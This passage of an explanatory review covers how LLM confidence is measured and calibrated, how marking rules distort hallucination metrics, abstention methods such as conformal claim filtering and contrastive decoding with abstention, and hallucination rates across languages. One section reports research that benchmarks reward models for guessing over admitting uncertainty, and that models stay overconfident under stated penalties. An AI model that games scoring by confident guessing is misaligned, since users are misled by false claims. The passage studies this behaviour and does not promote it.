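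On new questions from the same dataset, these values differed from the internal confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a value learned on one kind of question predicts confidence poorly on another.

Within a dataset, the hedges also differed little in value, with a standard deviation of only 8 to 29% of the average. The spread was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose values also changed little from one dataset to another. But the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges changed the most of the 13 models, with a rank correlation between datasets of only 0.32 (1 would mean the order never changed).

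For most other models, the order of hedges seemed similar across datasets. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it held steady for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. Because internal confidence here means agreement among samples, a falsehood that the model always repeats counts as a confident statement.

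Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' hedges with the correctness of their answers. They collected human ratings of 115 expressions from psychology studies ("toss-up" was rated 0.50, for instance) and used them as confidence scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems it was below 0.5, so more confident wording went with wrong answers slightly more often than chance.

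Duan and colleagues then learned a separate table of values for each model from its right and wrong answers, much as isotonic regression learns steps. For rare expressions, the method draws on the values of expressions with similar meanings. They report that it did better than other scores based on a single answer and about as well as methods that draw several samples. Like any calibration method, it needs labelled answers, and given the instability that Liu and Cohan found, the table should probably be rechecked on each new task.

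### How the marking rule changes the result

All of these measures depend on which answers were right, and researchers usually have a program decide that. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted anything below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Jane Austen" and the model answers, "The novel Pride and Prejudice was written by the English author Jane Austen", the score is 0.27, so the rule marks a correct answer as wrong because it is long. A confidence score that only tracks length can then appear to detect errors well.

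*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that judges whether the answer has the right meaning. The confidence scores and the answers stayed the same. The average AUROC over three English question sets changed as follows:

| Model and score | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
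| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |

In the worst case, the score for perplexity with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The small gains for Llama show that ROUGE doesn't always inflate a method's score, so no standard correction can be applied to older results. Simple measures of answer length, such as the average over several samples, did about as well as some more elaborate detectors.

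Human judgments support GPT-4o-mini over ROUGE as a marker. Three people labelled each of 200 Mistral answers. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Both are probably more precise on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many cases in which they disagreed. Still, about a quarter of the answers GPT-4o-mini flagged in this sample were correct, so its labels are not a gold standard.

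Marking errors also distort measured calibration. If the marker in the worked example had rejected 10 of the 48 right answers in the first group, that group's measured accuracy would be 0.63 instead of 0.8, and the ECE would double to 0.20 without any change in the model.

Papers also disagree about how to treat refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave refusals out of *OpenHalDet*. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0, so under the first rule it counts as confidently wrong.

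## How does calibrated confidence reduce unsupported claims?

Calibrated confidence reduces unsupported claims only when a system acts on it, because calibration alone doesn't correct any answers. A model that gets every question wrong and reports a confidence of 0 each time is perfectly calibrated, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A system that acts on its confidence might state an answer plainly at 0.95, hedge or search for evidence at 0.6, and decline at 0.2. It can also decline only part of a question. If a document gives a location but not the date that the user asked for, Huang notes, returning the location and withholding the date tells the user more than refusing altogether.

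### What declining costs

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The error among answered questions is the share of those answers that are wrong. Their product is the error per question asked, which is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. If the system gives only the 600 most confident answers and 90% of those are right, it makes 60 errors instead of 400, but it also withholds 60 correct answers. The last row shows what happens if it picks the 600 at random:

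| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error among answered | Error per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Answer the 600 most confident | 540 | 60 | 400 | 10% | 6% |
| Answer 600 at random | 360 | 240 | 400 | 40% | 24% |

Declining at random also lowers the error rate per question asked, because the system answers fewer questions. Only the error rate among answered questions can show whether the confidence score carried information.

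Ranking answers by confidence determines which ones the system withholds first, and calibration helps set the threshold for withholding them. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering with a probability p of being right gains p − L(1 − p) points on average. That is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L). With L = 3, the system should answer only when p is above 0.75. If an overconfident model assigns 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, the system would give those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. Recalibration would lower their confidence to 0.7, and the system would withhold them.

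### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold may have worked on past questions partly by luck. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for this possibility when setting the threshold. In conformal abstention, the system samples several responses, measures how similar they are, and declines to answer if the similarity is below a threshold. The developer calibrates this threshold to keep a chosen risk within a limit.

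Refusing a whole answer is wasteful when a long draft contains one bad claim. The method that Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) propose in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* removes the doubtful claims instead:

1. A language model splits the draft into separate claims.
2. The program scores each claim. The best practical score came from generating five more drafts and counting how many contained the claim.
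3. On n calibration drafts, people mark which claims the reference supports. For each draft, the program finds the safe threshold, the lowest one at which all remaining claims are supported and stay so at any higher threshold.
4. The program sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate that the developer will accept.
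5. In each new draft, the program deletes the claims that score below this threshold and merges the rest into a text.

Suppose a draft has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a false claim with a score of 0.6. Its safe threshold is just above 0.6. With 50 calibration drafts and α = 0.2, the program uses the 41st-lowest safe threshold. If that is 0.65, the program would remove both the false claim and the true claim scored 0.4 from a new draft with the same scores.

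The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim in a new output is supported. This holds because, if the new draft resembles the 50 calibration drafts, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among theirs. The chance that the 41st-lowest calibration threshold is high enough is therefore at least 41 in 51, or about 80.4%.

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one pool meet this condition. A threshold calibrated on questions about famous people carries no guarantee for questions about obscure people or questions in another language.

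The probability is also an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. If 80% of questions are about famous people and 90% of the outputs about them are fully supported, the average reaches 80% even if only 40% of the outputs about obscure people are fully supported. A claim counts as supported if the person or system checking it against the reference judges that it is. An empty output counts as correct.

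The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random scores, but poor scores lead to more true claims being deleted. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 English prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of outputs with no unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80%. On NQ, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth of the claims.

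In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter deleted his birth date and three supposed award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into halves for calibration and testing, the average result matched the target closely. Results from individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each half had only 25 drafts.

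Deleting claims is riskier in a chain of reasoning, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers generation towards texts whose claims score well, with an option to abstain. This approach kept the outputs more useful than filtering after generation did, especially when claims depended strongly on one another.

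### Tests that reward guessing

These methods withhold claims after the model has produced them. A model could also decline to answer on its own, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' usual tests discourage this. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well as a refusal. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

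They link this to errors that arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate then has a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their frequency in the training text. No pattern separates a true birthday from the 364 false ones, so the classifier often fails. A model with a small δ must therefore also state false birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

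A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how often the model produces certain texts, while confidence in an answer is about whether that answer is right. A model that learns to say "I don't know" can have a large δ and so avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that such errors are not inevitable. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but they argue that developers choose training methods using scores that penalise declining.

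Their remedy is to state the marking scheme in the question. The prompt asks for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. This is the threshold rule above solved for the penalty, which is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

### Errors and refusals in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, an English test. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages without and with the check, worked out from rounded scores:

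| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 28 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 45 → 37 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy without the check, but it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it declined a third of the questions. The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. Even with the check, the models answered 9 to 20% of the questions wrongly, presumably in many cases because the model made the same mistake twice. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table does not rank the models fairly. It also does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

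Judged by accuracy alone, the check would seem harmful in all four cases, and OpenAI's o4-mini would seem better than GPT-5-mini. On the same questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%, so its accuracy was 4.6 points lower but its error rate was 56 points lower. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

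With 1 point deducted for each error, announcing the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised them further, to 0.30 and 0.26. But the models were still badly overconfident when the prompt stated the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

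### Replies to the guessing argument

These negative scores show the limits of better marking at test time. A penalty deters a guess only if the model has low confidence in it, so it does not prevent a false claim in which the model has high confidence. Training under such penalties might make the model's confidence more accurate, but the February experiment changed only the prompts.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check improves scores at every stated penalty, including zero, but their experiment supports the claim about zero less directly. Because declining to answer could not help there, they replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The result shows that a second answer is useful with or without a penalty for errors, but declining still lowers accuracy when there is no penalty.

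It is also uncertain how much benchmarks influence the behaviour of released models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declines to answer, which lowers its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can accept such a loss. The argument shows that an incentive exists, but separate evidence would be needed to establish how much it affects training decisions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined ignores hedges such as "I would guess". Fairer scoring of trivia questions would not resolve the objection in CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025), which accepts their diagnosis but says that AI companies' tests don't measure what matters in a newsroom.

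Another criticism of the theory of errors from early training comes from *Innovation* (2026), which notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. Under that framework, if a model trained on Wikipedia produced a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia, the statement would count as a hallucination. The newer bound starts from separate sets of valid and erroneous statements, and the argument about marking doesn't depend on either framework.

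### How contrast distorts confidence

Contrastive decoding complicates any threshold based on token probabilities. With α = 1, context-aware decoding (CAD) counts the passage's effect on the odds between two tokens twice. Suppose two questions each have two candidate tokens, and the model gives the better one a probability of 0.6 with the passage. Without the passage, it is 0.6 for the first question and 0.2 for the second. CAD leaves the first at 0.6 and raises the second to 0.9. The increase reflects how much the passage changed the prediction, and a false passage can change it as much as a true one, so the new probability no longer estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

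Temperature scaling can't undo the change that context-aware decoding (CAD) makes to the model's probabilities, because it applies the same correction to every question, while CAD's adjustment depends on what the model predicted without the passage. CAD also affects agreement among samples if the program draws them from the adjusted probabilities.

DoLa also discards information. In Sakai and colleagues' formula, tokens that fail the plausibility constraint get a probability of zero. With the usual cut-off of 0.1, no other token can pass once the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91. The top token's probability then becomes exactly 1, whether the model gave it 0.92 or 0.9999, and no later correction can recover the difference.

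A developer can avoid part of the problem by using the contrast only to choose the answer and taking the confidence from the unadjusted model. The calibration set should then contain answers produced by the same contrastive method, since that method changes which answers are right. It is still unclear how large the distortion is in practice. The main tests of CAD and DoLa score the answers but don't compare the expected calibration error before and after the contrast.

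The difference between a model's predictions with and without a passage can be a confidence signal. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, sample ten answers with the passage and ten without it, then measure how much the passage reduces semantic entropy. A small reduction is ambiguous because the model may already have learned the answer or may have failed to use the passage. So they also measure agreement among all 20 answers and combine the two signals with a small trained network.

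On CoQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.892 with Llama-3-8B, against 0.867 for the best of six other scores. The lead was much larger with Qwen-14B on biomedical questions, at 0.794 against 0.677. The other scores did not include token probabilities, and the test did not measure calibration. Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the passage could answer.

### Declining inside the decoder

Contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA) makes refusal one of the predictions that the decoder combines. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, run the model on three prompts: the question alone, the question with the passage, and the question and passage with an instruction to abstain if the answer is unknown. At each token the decoder mixes their logits:

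z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 − w_p − w_c) z_a

The subscripts stand for the model's own (parametric) knowledge, the context and abstention. To set the weights, the program compares the entropy of each prediction with that of the same prompt after placeholders have replaced the question and passage. If r is the proportion by which the real text lowers the entropy, the weight for the model's own knowledge is r_p² / (r_p + r_c), and the weight for the context has r_c² on top. (The paper prints the subtraction inside r the other way round, which would contradict its description.)

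With r_p = 0.1 and r_c = 0.8, the context gets a weight of 0.71 and abstention gets 0.28. If the passage is unhelpful and r_c is only 0.2, abstention gets 0.83.

Kim and colleagues adjust entropies through a comparison with placeholders, which they call calibration. Removing this comparison lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of correct answers on NQ from 52.3% to 38.0%. The adjustment does not match confidence to accuracy, and they did not measure how well the two matched in this test.

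They tested CDA on four English-language question-answering models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In a quarter of the cases, the model had never answered correctly without a passage and the supplied passage was irrelevant, so it should have declined. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on NQ:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with passage | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0.3 | 49.9 |
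| CAD | 48.3 | 51.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) | 62.4 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 37.5 |
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.4 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| CDA | 52.3 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 38.3 |

CDA gave the fewest wrong answers per question, but its answers were no more reliable than those of ACD, which almost never declines. Compared with ACD, CDA gave 5 percentage points fewer wrong answers but also 10 points fewer right ones. Its 15 points of additional refusals were fairly well placed, with about 11 falling on cases where the model should have declined. The loss of right answers came mostly from wrong answers to answerable questions, which made up 19% of all cases for CDA and 13% for ACD.

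The trade-off was better on the other two datasets. The error rate among answered questions fell from 34.9% with ACD to 30.4% with CDA on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 32.7% to 28.0% on TriviaQA. CDA requires roughly twice as much computation as greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues assumed that every passage was factual, so their results don't measure how often CDA would repeat a false passage that made the model confident.

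## How much unsupported output is there in other languages, and how well can it be measured?

Nearly all the error rates so far come from English, and results for other languages differ widely. In one study, the rate of unsupported output was unrelated to the amount of training text available in a language. In another, a model answered 85% of questions properly in English but only 24% in Tamil. Some of this disagreement is real, because the tasks and models differ, but some comes from the programs that mark the answers, which often work less well outside English.

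### Long answers in 30 languages

The broadest of these studies, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), put 51,133 questions to 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The 30 languages ranged from German and Chinese to Sindhi but did not include English. GPT-4 wrote the questions from articles in each language's Wikipedia. A detector then compared each answer with the opening section of the article and labelled every token as supported or unsupported.

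The detector makes mistakes, so they corrected its count using two figures. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported tokens that the detector flags:

estimated rate = (precision / recall) × (flagged tokens / all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5. About 80 of the flagged tokens are actually unsupported. Because the detector finds only half of the unsupported tokens, the estimated total is 160, or 16% of all tokens.

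The models' rates of unsupported tokens, averaged over the languages, ranged from about 7% to 12%, and smaller models had higher rates overall. Hebrew had the highest rate (16.8%) and Sindhi the lowest (5.8%), although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. The rate did not correlate with a language's share of web text or with the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handle better, and those answers contained more unsupported tokens in total but not a larger share.

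The correction widens the gap between the two extremes, Hebrew and Sindhi. For Hebrew, the detector's precision was 83% and its recall only 33%, so the formula multiplies the flagged share by 2.5. For Sindhi it multiplies by 1.2. The corrected rates imply that the detector flagged about 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens, so most of the threefold difference between the corrected rates comes from the estimate of what the detector missed. If its recall on real Hebrew answers were 50%, the corrected Hebrew rate would be about 11%.

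The lack of correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to produce test data, so the sample excludes languages where a high rate of unsupported output seems most likely. Each language also had its own questions, so the Sindhi ones may have been easier.

### Higher rates in Icelandic and Tamil

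Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, which introduces the MultiWikiQHalluA data, did find higher rates in lower-resource languages. Their models had to answer a question from a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word, so this is a test of faithfulness. For each language they trained a small classifier on correct answers and on false ones that GPT-5-mini had written. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the classifier flagged at least one token:

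| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Cogito-32B | Cogito-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| German | 17 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Danish | 52 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Icelandic | 60 | 26 | 27 | 18 | 19 |

The order of the languages is the same for all five models. But the classifier mislabelled about 10% of tokens on a Danish test set, and it flagged only 7 to 8% of the four larger models' Danish tokens as unsupported. Thoresen and Smart did not correct for the classifier's errors, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages.

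They also point to tokenization. A word that is one token in English may be three in Icelandic, which gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If the classifier had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, it would flag about 5% of correct five-token answers and 14% of correct fifteen-token ones.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the widest gap between languages in *CCL-XCoT*. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered questions about Singaporean culture, and by their standard 85% of its answers were free of unsupported content in English, 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil. They describe the 24% as the rate in low-resource languages, but it is for Tamil alone. They translated the test set's 500 question-and-answer pairs from English. Language experts marked the answers by hand, so a weak automatic judge can't explain the gap.

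However, they required answers to be complete as well as correct. For example, one question asks what Singapore's "Kampong Spirit" is and where it comes from, and an answer that correctly describes the community spirit of village life but omits its origins counts as a failure. The 76% of Tamil answers that failed were therefore not all false. Chinese scored lower than Malay despite having far more training text, so the amount of text in a language does not alone determine how well a model can answer questions about Singapore in that language.

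### Translated myths

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, hired professionals to translate TruthfulQA, an English test of popular misconceptions, into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They then asked 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families the same questions in all five languages. Averaged over all 12 models, a trained judge model rated 61% of answers truthful in English, 60 to 62% in the three Romance languages and 49% in Basque. The researchers describe the differences between languages as smaller than expected.

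That average understates the gap because half of the models were base models, which often replied "I have no comment" in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. TruthfulQA counts that reply as truthful. As a result, the base models scored 46% in English and 54% in Galician. The six instruction-tuned models, which rarely gave such replies, averaged 76.5% in English, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque.

These models scored lower in Basque than in English, but the gap varied a lot. It was 11 points for Gemma-2-27B, 15 for Gemma-2-9B, 30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 for Llama-3.1-70B. Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, so the mix of languages in the training data may matter more.

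*Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered a different set of nine languages. Its score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. GPT-4 scored 69.8 in English, 56.5 in Thai, and between 67.9 and 72.5 in the other seven languages, which include Arabic and Japanese. Outside English, the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct scored from 24.6 in Thai to 57.9 in French.

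### Why the estimates differ

The studies count different things as failures:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Models | Failures in English | Failures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | A token the article doesn't support | 11 models, about 2–9 billion parameters | Not tested | 6% (Sindhi) to 17% (Hebrew) |
| Thoresen and Smart | An answer with a token the passage doesn't support | Five models, 0.6–70 billion | 1–7% | 18–60% (Icelandic) |
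| Calvo Figueras and colleagues | An untruthful answer | Six instruction-tuned models, 8–70 billion | 24% | 45% (Basque) |
| Zheng and colleagues | A wrong or incomplete answer | Llama-3.1-70B | 15% | 76% (Tamil) |

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per token stays the same. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, whatever the language, then 19% of two-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers contain at least one. Since models write more in the languages they handle well, counting faulty answers makes those languages look worse than counting faulty tokens does. Requiring answers to be complete has the opposite effect, because short answers are more likely to leave something out. This requirement may have widened the gap between English and Tamil in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

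The tasks also test different abilities. To copy an answer from an Icelandic passage, a model only has to read Icelandic, but to answer from memory in Tamil, it has to recall a fact that it may have learned only in English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, when asked for the capital of Irion County, correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

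Stronger models had smaller gaps in some of these comparisons. The difference between English and Icelandic was 53 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 16 for Cogito-70B. None of the rates here are for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which could have much smaller gaps between languages.

### How a judge creates or hides a gap

A judge can go wrong by missing unsupported claims or by flagging supported ones. If h is the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then:

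reported rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

With invented figures for one English judge and two weaker judges in other languages:

| Judge | True rate (h) | Caught (s) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Language A | 10% | 90% | 12% | 19.8% |
| Language B | 25% | 40% | 2% | 11.5% |

The model is as reliable in language A as in English, but the error rate measured using the judge is nearly twice as high in language A. In language B, the model makes two and a half times as many errors as in English, but the measured rates are almost the same.

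Researchers who know s and f for each language can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f) / (s − f). The formula from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues uses precision instead of f, but precision depends on how common errors are. They measured precision on passages after using GPT-4 to insert errors, probably more densely than errors occur in ordinary answers. If 40% of the test material were wrong, the judge for language A would have a precision of 83%, but at a true rate of 10%, its precision would be 45%. Applying the formula with 83% would then give an estimate of 18% instead of 10%.

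In a check across five languages, estimates based on GPT-4's labels correlated strongly (0.83) with estimates based on human labels. The choice of labels still matters when comparing two languages. Suppose the detector flags 10% of tokens in both German and Arabic. Correcting for its precision and recall as measured against GPT-4's labels gives rates of 10.4% for German and 12.5% for Arabic. Using human labels instead gives 7.9% and 13.9%, so the gap grows from 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points for the same answers.

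The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4 either. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues accepted only annotators whose labels in a trial agreed with GPT-4's to a set degree. Where five people had labelled the same passages, the researchers kept the labels of the person who agreed most with GPT-4.

Translated TruthfulQA shows the effect of the marking method on real answers. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had people mark answers to 100 of the questions. The table compares their marks with two automatic scores on the full set, averaged over Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, all instruction-tuned:

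| Marked by | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 68 | 65 | 60 | 48 |
| Judge model | 75 | 73 | 71 | 68 | 57 |
| Multiple choice (MC2) | 58 | 59 | 58 | 59 | 52 |

The gap between English and Basque was 21 points when human raters judged the output and 18 when the judge model did. On multiple choice, the gap was 6 points for Basque and there was none for Galician. A researcher who used only multiple choice would conclude that language makes little difference.

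The judge model did this well only after training on translated examples. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. An older judge, based on Llama-2-7B and trained only on English, agreed with the human marks with a kappa of 0.71 in English and 0.20 in Basque. The judge that Calvo Figueras and colleagues chose, based on Gemma-2-9B and trained on all five languages, reached 0.74 and 0.60. This judge was still less dependable in Basque, the language with the largest gap.

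Detectors that read a model's hidden states seem to have a similar weakness. With Mistral-7B on the HaluEval test, *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports scores of 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French, and Amharic was the hardest of its four languages. Entailment models raise the same concern. If one wrongly classifies a Bengali sentence that restates its source, it will label a faithful answer unsupported. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Kang and colleagues, which found that metrics developed to detect unsupported output in English fall short in other languages.

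### Translation and culture

Machine translation seems good enough for measuring average scores, at least on TruthfulQA. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues repeated their test on a version translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction-tuned models' averages moved by a point or less in every language, and the differences were not statistically significant. In each experiment, the judge's verdict changed on about 100 of the 817 questions, often because a synonym had changed the model's answer, but these changes cancelled out in the average. Liu and colleagues had three native speakers check each of GPT-4's translations, found 96.4% of them accurate, and then corrected the rest.

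Names are harder to translate. While building their test from facts about places, Datta and colleagues found that some programs translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future". They chose GPT-4o-mini, which translated correctly in about 90% of the cases they checked. Most of the remaining errors were misspellings or different ways of writing a name in another script.

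Such variations can affect scores because the marking rule accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer letter for letter. The rule agreed with human judgment in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages. If a model were right 80% of the time in two languages and the rule rejected 5% of the right answers in one and 12% in the other, the scores would be 76% and 70%. The models also tended to reply in English to questions in other languages, which researchers call off-target output. The rule would mark "Mertzon" in Latin letters wrong if the reference answer were in Bengali script. To reduce the problem, Datta and colleagues used prompts to tell the models to answer in the right language.

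Even a perfect translation of a benchmark keeps the cultural assumptions of the original. One TruthfulQA question, for example, is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States. Calvo Figueras and colleagues translated such questions without adapting them, so that every language had the same test. Their Basque version therefore measures whether models repeat American myths, not Basque ones. They split the questions into 288 about universal facts, such as why chameleons change colour, and 529 that depend on a place or time. All the instruction-tuned models did better on the universal questions, some with scores close to 90%. A test limited to universal facts would be fairer across languages but would leave out many of the local questions that people ask.

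### Checking facts against smaller Wikipedias

For longer texts, many studies use FActScore. A program splits a text, usually a biography, into single-fact statements, looks up passages about the person, and has a language model decide whether the passages support each statement. The score is the percentage of supported statements. In *FActScore*, Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues report an error of less than 2% for their automatic version in English. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) extended the measure to 19 languages. They found that scores for LLaMA, Qwen and Aya models varied between languages, especially between high- and low-resource ones.

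To see how well the measure itself works outside English, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, hired two native speakers each for Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4 wrote 100 biographies per language, with these results:

| | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant biographies | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| Irrelevant biographies | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Declined | 27 | 29 | 3 |
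| Facts per relevant biography | 81 | 62 | 46 |
| Facts supported by Wikipedia in that language | 87% | 78% | 74% |

The last row covers only the relevant biographies, so it greatly overstates how well GPT-4 did in Bengali. When GPT-4 could not write about someone, it usually declined in Spanish but usually wrote something irrelevant in Bengali. Counting each irrelevant biography as having no supported facts would make the average about 86% in Spanish and 52% in Bengali, widening the gap from 12 points to over 30.

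Vu and colleagues then replaced the human markers with language models. GPT-4 overestimated the scores and Gemini Pro underestimated them. Mistral and GPT-3.5 would both exaggerate the Bengali deficit. Mistral came close to the human scores in Spanish and Arabic but scored Bengali far too low, while GPT-3.5 was about right in Bengali but scored the other two languages too high.

Errors also occur earlier in the process. When GPT-3.5 split texts into facts, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. In a separate test on translated material, the search program's top five passages included the most relevant one 86% of the time in English but only 52% in Bengali. When the search misses the right passage, a true statement can count as unsupported.

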